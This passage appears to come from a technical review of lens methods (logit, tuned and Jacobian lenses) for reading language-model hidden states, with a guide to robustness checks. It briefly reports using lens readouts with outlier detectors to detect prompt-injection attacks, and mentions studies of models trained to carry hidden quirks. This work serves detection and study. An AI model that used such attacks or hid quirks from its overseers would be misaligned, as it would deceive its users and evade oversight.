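| MNLI | 0.95 / 0.98 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 | 54.3% / 0.0% |
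| QNLI | 0.93 / 0.99 | 0.68 / 1.00 | 1.00 | 54.3% / 0.0% |
| QQP | 0.90 / 1.00 | 0.79 / 1.00 | 1.00 | 60.7% / 6.5% |
| SciQ | 0.75 / 0.62 | 0.70 / 0.64 | 0.75 | 95.5% / 62.6% |
| SST-2 | 0.78 / 1.00 | 0.61 / 1.00 | 1.00 | 82.9% / 49.1% |

The tuned lens did better than the logit lens on most tasks, by a margin that depended on the detector. On QNLI, it raised the score by 0.32 with LOF but by only 0.06 with the isolation forest. The logit lens's readouts therefore contained most of the signal, and LOF failed to detect it. LOF relies on distances, so a few layers with large, noisy readouts could outweigh the others, whereas rescaling a layer doesn't affect an isolation forest.

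This may also explain why Liu and colleagues found no benefit from the tuned lens when they predicted whether a model's answer was correct. They trained their classifier on labelled examples, so it could learn to ignore noisy layers. An outlier detector trained without examples of attacks has no labels to learn this from, so a cleaner readout helps it more.

On SciQ, a set of science questions, the logit lens did better than the tuned lens with both detectors. With the isolation forest, the 95% confidence intervals don't overlap (0.71 to 0.79 for the logit lens and 0.57 to 0.69 for the tuned lens). The attack was less successful on SciQ, where the model still answered 62.6% of the injected questions correctly. This could make injected prompts harder to detect with any lens, but it doesn't explain why the tuned lens did worse.

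Someone who only wants to detect attacks does not clearly need either lens. The baseline scored 1.00 on six of the nine tasks, and the tuned lens beat it only on ARC-Challenge. The lens matters more to a researcher who wants to know which answers the model favoured at intermediate layers, but a high detection score is weak evidence that the lens identifies those answers correctly.

### Steps that the tuned lens skips

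Belrose and colleagues interpret the layers of a transformer as successive updates to a prediction of the next token. Under the tuned lens, the prediction usually approaches the final output smoothly, with lower perplexity at each layer. This smoothness comes partly from the method, because every translator has the same target, the final output, and later hidden states usually contain more information about it. A smooth approach can therefore hide an intermediate step, as it did when Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached "red" by way of "Mars".

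Gurnee and colleagues tested this on Claude Sonnet 4.5 with six sets of prompts. In each prompt, the model has to work out a concept that appears in neither the input nor the output. The sets cover multi-step questions, word associations, multilingual prompts, the order of operations in arithmetic, poetry and typos. The researchers chose one token position in each prompt and checked whether the concept was among a lens's top k tokens at any layer. They combined the results for different values of k into a score that equals 1 if the lens always ranks the concept first.

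The Jacobian lens, the researchers' readout based on average derivatives, scored highest on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest on multi-step questions and word associations, and substantial on the other four. The tuned lens did worse than both and recovered almost nothing on word associations and poetry. In those two sets, the researchers read the hidden state at a full stop or a line break, where the next token has little to do with the concept. The tuned lens is trained to match the model's final next-token prediction, but this test measured whether it recovered the concept.

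The same problem appears with individual prompts. When the model did arithmetic, the Jacobian lens and the logit lens both showed the intermediate result "nine" before the answer "seven". When it read the sequence of a fluorescent protein, the Jacobian lens showed a series of related concepts, the logit lens showed mostly noise, and the tuned lens showed the next letter of the sequence.

How much the choice of lens matters depends on depth. In the first third of Claude Sonnet 4.5, none of the three lenses gave meaningful readouts. From about 38% to 58% of the way through, the Jacobian lens began to show intermediate concepts that the logit lens mostly missed. From 62% to 92%, the logit lens increasingly agreed with the Jacobian lens, while the tuned lens still differed from both. In the last few layers, all three showed the next token.

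Gurnee and colleagues also tested the lenses by intervention. They swapped one intermediate concept's direction for another's and checked whether the output changed to match. The output did change to match substantially more often with the Jacobian lens's directions than with those of either other lens, in models of three sizes. This is stronger evidence than the readouts, because a lens could display the right word even if its direction for that word isn't the one the model uses.

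Another of the researchers' experiments suggests that training on the output contributes to the skipping. To handle words that span several tokens, they built a "template lens", which averages the hidden states just before the model is about to produce a given word and finds the direction that best separates them from the rest. Like the tuned lens, it learns from what predicts the output, and it also sometimes skipped to the answer in early layers. But it recovered single-token intermediate concepts about as well as the Jacobian lens did, so a readout can learn from correlations and still show intermediate steps.

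One relevant difference may be how the two lenses treat common words. The template lens subtracts the average of all the other words' templates, so a word doesn't score higher just for being frequent. Training rewards the tuned lens for reproducing how often the model gives each answer. If this is why "red" ranks above "Mars", correcting for frequency should reveal more of the intermediate concepts, though nobody seems to have tried it.

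The objection is strongest for studies that look only at the top token. Gurnee and colleagues found "Mars" and "nine" at lower ranks in some of the tuned lens's readouts. A looser threshold, such as Hong and colleagues' top 100 tokens, can still detect a concept that the final answer has pushed out of first place, but it also allows more accidental matches.

### Does Llama think in English?

Wendler and colleagues (2024) avoided the tuned lens for a similar reason in *Do Llamas Work in English?* They prompted Llama 2 in languages other than English and used the logit lens to see which language appeared in the middle layers. When the model translated the French "fleur" into Chinese, for example, the English "flower" could appear before the Chinese word.

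A tuned lens would learn to turn the same intermediate state into the Chinese word, because the model eventually outputs that word. Training would remove the signal the researchers wanted to measure, so a tuned lens's failure to show English in this experiment would be weak evidence against English as an intermediate step.

Results from Claude Sonnet 4.5 support this concern. On a multilingual prompt, Gurnee and colleagues found that the logit lens and the Jacobian lens showed "opposite", then "big" or "large", then the answer. The tuned lens showed the answer from early on, with "big" only at lower ranks.

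But keeping the logit lens doesn't settle what the English words mean. The hidden state might represent the English word itself, or a concept that belongs to no language but lies closest to the English word's column in the unembedding. Wendler and colleagues prefer the second kind of explanation, in which the model's concepts are closer to English than to other languages. The lens would display "flower" in either case. Telling them apart would take an experiment that changes the language and the concept separately.

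### Frequent words in early layers

The tuned lens can also add to the story told across layers. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta and colleagues (2025) used it and found that the top predictions in early layers were mostly very common tokens. They interpret these as initial guesses that later layers refine using the context. The lens alone could produce the same pattern, a possibility they consider.

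To see why, suppose an early hidden state contains no useful information about the next token. The translator must then give the same distribution q for every text. The choice of q that minimises the average divergence from the model's outputs is the average of those outputs,

q(v) = E[p(v)],

where p(v) is the model's final probability for token v. The highest-ranked tokens in this average are the most common ones, such as "the" and the comma. The readout would look like a sensible first guess even though the layer had made none.

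The tuned lens comes close to this extreme in the early layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, where it differs from the logit lens almost only by the constant it adds. The frequent words in such a readout describe what the later layers add on average, so it would be misleading to credit them to the early layers. Later layers usually replace these words, but they would replace a constant guess as well as a real one, so the replacement doesn't show which kind of guess it was.

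Checking whether the frequent words vary with the text would be more informative. If the early readout favours "of" after "because" and "the" after "in", the hidden state must be contributing something, so the lens's constant can't be the whole explanation. That still wouldn't show that the model uses that contribution as a guess.

Common words can also distort comparisons between lenses. In a replication of the Jacobian lens on GPT-2, one variant kept only the largest 1% of the entries in the lens's matrix. This variant ranked the model's next token higher than the logit lens did at 7 of 11 layers, but its top predictions across 60 prompts consisted of only nine different tokens, all generic filler. Because common tokens are often correct or nearly so, a readout can score well by listing them regardless of the text.

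### The Jacobian lens on other models

Without that modification, the Jacobian lens did much worse than the logit lens on GPT-2. On GPT-2 small, it gave the model's own next token a worse rank at all 11 layers tested. On GPT-2 medium, it did worse at 22 of 23 layers, and the two lenses were nearly equal at the remaining one (rank 221 for the Jacobian lens and 220 for the logit lens). This appears to contradict the results from Claude Sonnet 4.5.

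The GPT-2 replication measured how well each lens predicts the next token. Gurnee and colleagues also found the Jacobian lens worst on this measure. Through most of Claude Sonnet 4.5, its predictions diverged from the model's output even more than the logit lens's did. They claim the Jacobian lens is better at showing intermediate concepts, which the replication did not test.

The replication's second test is harder to reconcile with the theory. At layer 9 of the small GPT-2, the Jacobian lens did worse than the logit lens on each of the next five tokens by 8 to 9 nats, which means it gave them roughly 3,000 to 8,000 times less probability on a geometric average. In the medium version, the gap widened from about 5 nats for the first of these tokens to about 7 for the last. The Jacobian lens might have been expected to predict later tokens well, because it averages a hidden state's effect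 on the current and later positions.

Some of the failure may come from how the lens was fitted. The replication used 30 sequences of text and then 150, compared with 1,000 for Claude, although Gurnee and colleagues found that as few as 10 were enough to beat the other lenses on their tests. The opening tokens of each sequence mattered more. Leaving out the first 32 improved the average rank in early layers about 20-fold, from 8,320 to 408, but it was still far behind the logit lens. On Claude, leaving out the first few tokens made no meaningful difference. A fitting method that works on one model can therefore work badly on another, and the logit lens already works unusually well on GPT-2.

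*JLence*, an independent reproduction on four open models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, reports more favourable results. It tracked the rank of "Paris" across the layers for a question asking for the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands.

| Model | "Paris" under the Jacobian lens | "Paris" under the logit lens |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Rank 2 to 4 by layers 7 to 13 | Rank 173 to 7,962 in the middle layers |
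| Qwen2.5-7B | Rank 11 to 61 by layers 8 to 10 | Rank 50,000 to 120,000 in the middle layers |
| Gemma-2-2b | Rank about 89 by layers 7 to 8 | Rank 5,000 to 192,000 in the middle layers |
| Gemma-2-9b | First place by layer 25 | First place by layer 31 |

"Paris" clearly appears earlier with the Jacobian lens, but it is the final answer, so critics of the tuned lens would call this skipping ahead. The intermediate step, "France", is better evidence. It ranked first at layer 6 in Qwen2.5-1.5B and stayed near the top alongside "Paris" in Gemma-2-9b. But both words are closely associated with the Eiffel Tower, so their appearance doesn't prove that the model reasoned from the tower to the country and then to its capital. A question whose answer has no direct link to its opening clue would be a better test.

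*JLence* also measured how often each lens's top token matched the model's. In the middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B, the logit lens matched as often as the Jacobian lens or more often. At layer 19 of Qwen2.5-7B, the Jacobian lens matched 10.7% of the time and the logit lens 2.7%. The Jacobian lens's high divergence from the output in the much larger Claude Sonnet 4.5 doesn't fit the simple trend of improvement with size that these results and those from GPT-2 might suggest. The measures also differ, so a lens can match the model's top token more often and still have a higher divergence, if it gives that token almost no probability when it misses.

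In the reproduction, the causal results transferred only in part. Swapping the direction for "France" with the one for "China" changed the model's answers about capital, language, continent and currency together. But in Gemma-2-9b, the same swap also changed the answer for Germany from Berlin to Beijing, so it had altered something broader than France. Removing the 40 main directions of the Jacobian lens from that model reduced performance on multi-step reasoning by 35.6%, compared with 31.8% for random directions. The lens's directions don't seem to be especially important for reasoning in models of this size, although they are in Claude.

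*Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) gives another example of the Jacobian lens showing what the logit lens misses. It applies both lenses to models that run the same layers several times. One task required a model to keep track of a sport without naming it. At layer 42, the Jacobian lens gave the sport a probability of 0.54, while the logit lens showed fragments of punctuation. In another model, Huginn-0125, the logit lens already showed the right word throughout, though weakly, and the Jacobian lens only made it stand out more. These are single examples chosen as illustrations, but the contrast suggests that the benefit of the Jacobian lens depends on how much the coordinates of a model's intermediate states differ from those of its output.

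Researchers must also decide which version of a model to fit the lens on. *Silent Dissent* (2026), a study of AI agents that give in to a majority, uses the logit lens and the Jacobian lens to look for an agent's original premise. The published lens for its Gemma model came from the base version, so the study fitted a new one on the instruction-tuned version and kept the published lens as a secondary check. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026), which studies models trained to have hidden quirks, instead fits the lens on the model from before this training and combines it with the trained model's unembedding. A lens fitted beforehand will miss any change that training makes to how the later layers use a direction.

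Even with the right model, one average derivative may not suit every context. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* therefore sorts each layer's hidden states into eight clusters, calculates an average derivative for each cluster and combines these averages with learned weights. "The Jacobian lens" can refer to readouts that differ in their training text, model version and method of averaging. A result from one may not hold for another.

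## How can a researcher check that a result does not depend on the readout?

A researcher can repeat the analysis with another lens, keeping everything else the same. If the result changes, it depends on the readout. If it doesn't change, the researcher still has to rule out that the two lenses agree for reasons unrelated to the model, such as a shared tendency to list common words. A fuller check has six steps, each of which catches a different error.

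1. State which quantity the result is about. This catches claims about one thing that rest on measurements of another.
2. Repeat the analysis with the logit lens, the tuned lens and a lens based on derivatives. This catches results that appear under only one readout.
3. Run each lens on shuffled weights and on an untrained model. This catches patterns that come from the lens or the architecture.
4. Retrain the translators on other data and from other starting points. This catches results that depend on a single training run.
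5. Measure the agreement and its uncertainty. This catches differences that are no larger than the noise.
6. Test the most important findings by intervening on the model. This catches errors that all the lenses share.

None of the studies described so far did all six steps, but researchers have tried most of them separately, some on other interpretability methods.

### Deciding what to measure

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper, is named after a 2009 experiment in which a standard analysis of brain scans found signs of social emotion in a dead fish. It lists four ways interpretability results fail. One is a mismatch between claim and measurement, as when a researcher shows that a probe can decode a concept and then reports that the network computes it. The others are random error, explanations that fit the model poorly, and incompatible explanations that fit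 equally well.

To avoid a mismatch, the researcher should choose between at least four quantities.

| Quantity | Most suitable readout | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| The next-token prediction that a hidden state supports | Tuned lens | Compare the readout with the model's output on new text |
| A component's direct effect on a logit | The unembedding, without a translator | Replace the component's output and hold the other components fixed |
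| A component's total effect on a logit | Jacobian lens, as an estimate | Replace the component's output and let later layers respond |
| Decodable content | Probe | Measure accuracy on new examples and compare it with an untrained model |

The significance of a disagreement between lenses depends on the claim being tested. A tuned lens result can't refute the claim that an attention head directly adds 2 to the logit for "Paris", because the tuned lens doesn't estimate direct contributions. But if the claim is that the head makes the model more likely to answer "Paris", the response of later layers matters, so a disagreement between the lenses is relevant.

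Researchers should choose the quantity before they see the results, since otherwise they could pick whichever one suits the lens they prefer. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* concedes that its framework can't prevent a self-serving choice. The framework can only require researchers to report what they chose.

### Changing only the lens

To compare the three lenses fairly, the researcher should apply them to the same vectors, handle normalisation in the same way and produce lists of the same length. When applying the tuned lens to weights, they should leave out its constant b. They should also train the translators and fit the Jacobian lens on the same text, because different texts might make the lists differ.

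The researcher can check for any constant left in the readout by comparing the top-token lists for v and −v, which should share no tokens.

The researcher should also check how much the lenses differ before treating their agreement as evidence. Without the constant, the tuned lens is almost the same as the logit lens in the early layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, so matching word lists there would provide little independent confirmation. The Jacobian lens is a more useful check because researchers compute it instead of training it from the identity, although it also ends with the unembedding.

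### Comparing each lens with its own baseline

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) showed that a method can produce convincing results that have little to do with the model. Saliency maps are meant to highlight the parts of an image that influenced a classifier. The researchers took Inception v3, a network trained to recognise objects in photographs, and replaced its weights with random numbers in 17 stages, starting at the output. Two methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, gave almost the same maps throughout, even after the network had lost everything it had learned. An edge detector, which uses no model, gave similar pictures.

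In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on images with randomly reassigned labels until the networks had memorised over 95% of the labels. Some maps still highlighted plausible parts of the image, such as most of a handwritten digit. Plain gradients passed both tests because their maps changed substantially.

The shuffled weights in the tuned lens paper served the same purpose for word lists. A researcher can shuffle a layer's trained weights or replace them with new random ones, as *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) notes in a review of saliency methods. But shuffling can remove more than the learned themes. If a few coordinates of a weight matrix have much larger values than the rest, shuffling all the entries spreads those values across every coordinate, and the real weights might then score higher only because of those few coordinates. Shuffling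 the entries within each coordinate avoids this. Another option is to rotate the weight vectors randomly, which keeps their lengths and the angles between them but points them in arbitrary directions.

An untrained model is a baseline for the whole analysis, including the hidden states. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on the same models with random weights. They sampled 100 features from each autoencoder and had another language model describe each one. They then scored each description by how well it identified the tokens that activate the feature.

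In many settings, the trained and random models got similar scores, particularly at the larger sizes. Scores fell close to chance only in a control that replaced every token's embedding with fresh noise each time the token appeared. The number of different tokens that activated a feature did distinguish trained models from random ones. Features in the random models typically responded to one or a few tokens at every layer, while features in the trained models responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers. The descriptions of the random models' features may therefore have been accurate, but those features mostly responded to individual words.

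Heap and colleagues used several kinds of random model, and the choice matters for word lists. A completely untrained model is too weak a baseline because its unembedding is also random. Words with related meanings don't have similar columns, so no lens could produce a coherent list from it. One of their variants is a stricter test because it keeps the trained embedding and unembedding and randomises everything else. The tuned lens also needs new translators for each random model, because the old ones were trained to predict the output of different layers.

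The researcher should then compare each lens with its own baseline. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends a standard formula for this:

p = (1 + number of random runs that score at least as high as the real one) / (B + 1),

where B is the number of random runs. If 1 of 99 random runs matches or beats the real score, p is 0.02.

The paper used this formula to compare linear probes on BERT with probes on 100 copies with random weights. In classifying film reviews as positive or negative, probes on every layer of the real model did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the random copies. A likely reason is that a random network still gives each word a consistent vector, so a probe can learn which words tend to appear in positive reviews. In identifying parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did significantly better than those on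 the random copies.

### Retraining the translators

A tuned lens comes from one training run, and another run might give different word lists. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured this kind of variation for circuits, small sets of connections between components that together reproduce some behaviour. They made 100 new datasets by drawing prompts from the original dataset with replacement, then searched for the circuit again on each one. They compared pairs of circuits using the Jaccard index, the number of connections in both circuits divided by the number in at least one.

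The average index over three models and three tasks was 0.561. At that value, two circuits of equal size share about 72% of their connections. The circuits were more stable when the researchers reworded the prompts, with an average of 0.799.

Changing the search settings could make a much bigger difference. In one comparison on Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, a circuit with 10 connections had an index of only 0.086 with the 28-connection reference circuit, which means they shared three connections. Yet the two reproduced the model's answers about equally well, with error rates of 20% and 19%. Translators could likewise have nearly equal training losses but produce different word lists.

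Retraining with new random seeds may not reveal that a result depends on the readout. Belrose and colleagues start every translator at the identity, so a new seed changes only which texts it sees and in what order. If the hidden states at layer 5 hardly vary along some direction, the training text contains almost no information about how the matrix A should treat that direction, and A will stay close to the identity there. A weight vector that points this way will then get much the same token list from every seed, but only because every run started from the same matrix. If the researcher adds small random numbers to that starting matrix, the list may change while the training loss stays the same.

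It is therefore better to vary the text source, the starting matrix and the weight decay as well as the seed. The Jacobian lens needs a similar check, since its results on GPT-2 depended heavily on which tokens it was fitted on.

A difference between lenses is meaningful only if it is larger than the spread between runs. For example, suppose two tuned lenses trained on different text share six of their top ten tokens. If the logit lens also shares six with each of them, it differs from them no more than they differ from each other.

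### Measuring agreement

For word lists, the simplest measure is the share of the top k tokens that two lenses have in common. The overlap between the two lenses' lists for shuffled weights is a better baseline than the overlap between random lists, which is too low because some tokens appear in many lists. Two random lists of ten from GPT-2's vocabulary would share 0.002 tokens on average.

Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average Jaccard index is above 0.8 over at least 100 resampled datasets. Two lists of ten tokens would have to share about nine to reach 0.8. This threshold may be too strict for word lists, since "Paris" and "paris" are different tokens.

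Rank correlation is more useful for comparing components than tokens. Suppose two lenses rank 50,257 tokens in the same order, except that the first lens's top ten are in the middle of the second's ranking. Their top-ten lists would share no tokens, but the Spearman correlation would still be 0.9997. In a ranking of a few hundred attention heads, each head has much more influence on the correlation.

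Ignoring signs can also change the result of a comparison. For two of the saliency methods that Adebayo and colleagues tested, the maps from the real and randomised networks remained well correlated when the researchers ignored the sign of each entry. When they kept the signs, the correlation dropped to zero almost as soon as they had randomised the top layers. In logit attribution, the sign shows whether a component raises or lowers the logit of the right answer, so the researcher should keep it.

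For coherence scores, the researcher can use a standardised gap:

(mean score for real weights − mean score for shuffled weights) / standard deviation of the shuffled scores.

The standard deviation comes from the individual shuffled vectors under the same lens. The following example uses invented numbers for 500 weight vectors.

| | Logit lens | Tuned lens |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score, real weights | 0.11 | 0.17 |
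| Mean score, shuffled weights | 0.07 | 0.12 |
| Gap | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Standard deviation, shuffled weights | 0.010 | 0.025 |
| Standardised gap (95% interval) | 4.0 (3.5 to 4.6) | 2.0 (1.6 to 2.4) |

The tuned lens has the higher raw score and the larger gap, but the logit lens has the larger standardised gap. If the shuffled scores follow a bell curve, 1% of them will exceed 0.093 under the logit lens and 0.178 under the tuned lens. A real vector with an average score passes the threshold only under the logit lens. The logit lens's lists are therefore better evidence of learned structure, although they may still contain the wrong words. The researcher can also count how many of the 500 real vectors pass the threshold and compare that with the about five expected by chance.

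The intervals come from a bootstrap, which repeats the calculation many times on samples drawn with replacement from the original data. The resampled units should be roughly independent. *Surrogate Fidelity*, for example, resampled whole prompts 1,000 times, not the individual sentences it had deleted from them. For singular vectors, the equivalent is to resample whole attention heads, because the vectors within a head are perpendicular to one another and so not independent. To compare two lenses, the researcher should use the same samples for both and calculate an interval for the difference between their results.

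### Testing the findings in the model

All three lenses use the same unembedding, so only an intervention can show whether they share an error. To test the word list a lens gives for a weight vector, the researcher can add that vector to the hidden state at its layer, run the rest of the model and check whether the listed tokens become more probable. To test a claim about a component's total effect, the researcher can remove or replace the component's output. Both tests need new texts and a comparison with random vectors or components.

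The vectors on which the lenses disagree are the most useful to test. Suppose the logit lens gives "France, Italy" for a vector and the tuned lens gives "seven, eight". Adding the vector to the hidden state should raise the probability of one pair more than the other. Repeating this for the 20 vectors on which the lenses disagree most would show which lens is usually right, with much less work than testing every vector.

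A few prompts won't be enough for this check. When Méloux and colleagues measured exact causal effects in GPT-2 small, the effect of a typical connection varied between prompts with a standard deviation of about half its mean. With that much variation, the standard error over 25 prompts would be about 10% of the mean. Fast gradient-based approximations varied more, with standard deviations often exceeding the mean.

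The result also depends on how the researcher intervenes. Méloux and colleagues added noise to the token embeddings at strengths from 0.01 to 5 and found that the strength changed which connections seemed important. Trying more than one kind of replacement is therefore safer.

Because of self-repair, a component may matter even if removing it changes nothing. The researcher can check for this by holding the later components fixed, or by adding more of the component's output instead of removing it.

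Even very close agreement can be misleading without this step. *Surrogate Fidelity* measured how much attention five open models gave each sentence of a prompt, and the scores agreed closely, with a median r² of 0.904 between pairs of models. But the scores had little to do with the models' answers. When the researchers deleted the sentences, the scores explained only about 0.5% of the variance in how much the answers changed.

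Different lenses can also share an error. If a translator for GELU-4L corrected for the erasure of head L0H2 only in its constant b, the tuned lens would overstate that head's effect, as the logit lens does.

### What to conclude from each pattern

| Pattern across the lenses | Intervention | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| All agree and beat their baselines | Confirms the result | The result does not depend on the choice between these lenses |
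| All agree and beat their baselines | Contradicts the result | The lenses share an error, unless another component has compensated for the change |
| All agree, but find the same in shuffled weights or an untrained model | Unnecessary | The result comes from the lens, the vocabulary or the architecture |
| The tuned and Jacobian lenses agree, but the logit lens differs | Confirms the first two | Later layers change what the direction means, and the logit lens misses this |
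| Only the tuned lens shows the result | Shows no effect | The direction probably predicts the output without affecting it |
| The logit and Jacobian lenses show an intermediate concept, but the tuned lens does not | Confirms the concept | Training on the final output has probably hidden the concept |
| The lenses differ no more than retrained translators do | Either outcome | There is no good evidence that the choice of lens matters |
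| The words differ, but the components keep their order | Confirms the order | The ranking is reliable, but the words are not |
| No lens shows the result, but a probe does | Shows an effect | The model uses the information without expressing it as a likely next token |

### Cost and the limits of random baselines

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that these checks do not take too much work, because many baselines take a single run of the model or less, researchers can reuse stored activations for the bootstrap, and 20 random runs are enough to get p below 0.05. The figure of 20 holds for only one test. A researcher who tests 12 layers and divides the threshold by 12 to correct for the multiple tests needs at least 239 random runs.

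The tuned lens also takes longer to check than most methods because it needs training. At the speed Belrose and colleagues report, training translators for 20 untrained models could take up to 20 hours. Checks with shuffled or rotated weights are much faster because a researcher can reuse the existing translators. It would make sense to run hundreds of these checks and use only a few untrained models.

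The paper exempts exploratory work, which aims to find hypotheses, from the full procedure. If a researcher uses word lists only to choose which components to ablate, the ablation will show which choices were bad. The earlier steps matter more when the word lists are themselves the evidence, as in a claim that most of a model's weight vectors have recognisable themes.

A more serious objection is that random baselines can mislead. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used specially created images that contained several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided Backpropagation, which had failed the original test, now highlighted the right object and gave clearly different maps for a random network. Whether a method passes can therefore depend on the task.

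Adebayo and colleagues acknowledge that a network's architecture alone can produce useful representations, even when its weights are random. Heap and colleagues suggest that sparse autoencoders may be accurately describing the simple computation that a random transformer performs. If a trained model scores no better than the random baseline, that therefore doesn't prove the trained model lacks the structure being measured. In the BERT experiment, for instance, much of the information about parts of speech was already available from the token embeddings.

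Random baselines are good at exposing false positives, but to catch false negatives, a researcher can test the lens on a case where the correct result is known. For example, they could rotate every hidden state at layer 5 by a known matrix R, train a new translator on the rotated states, and use it to read the rotated weight vectors. If A was the best matrix for the original states, the best one for the rotated states is AR⁻¹. Since AR⁻¹(Rv) = Av, the tuned lens should give the same word lists as before, while the logit lens should give unrelated words. If the tuned lens's lists changed, the training would have failed to undo the rotation, perhaps because the translator starts at the identity and weight decay keeps pulling it back. Repeating the test with increasingly large rotations would show how much drift the tuned lens can correct before its word lists for weights become unreliable.
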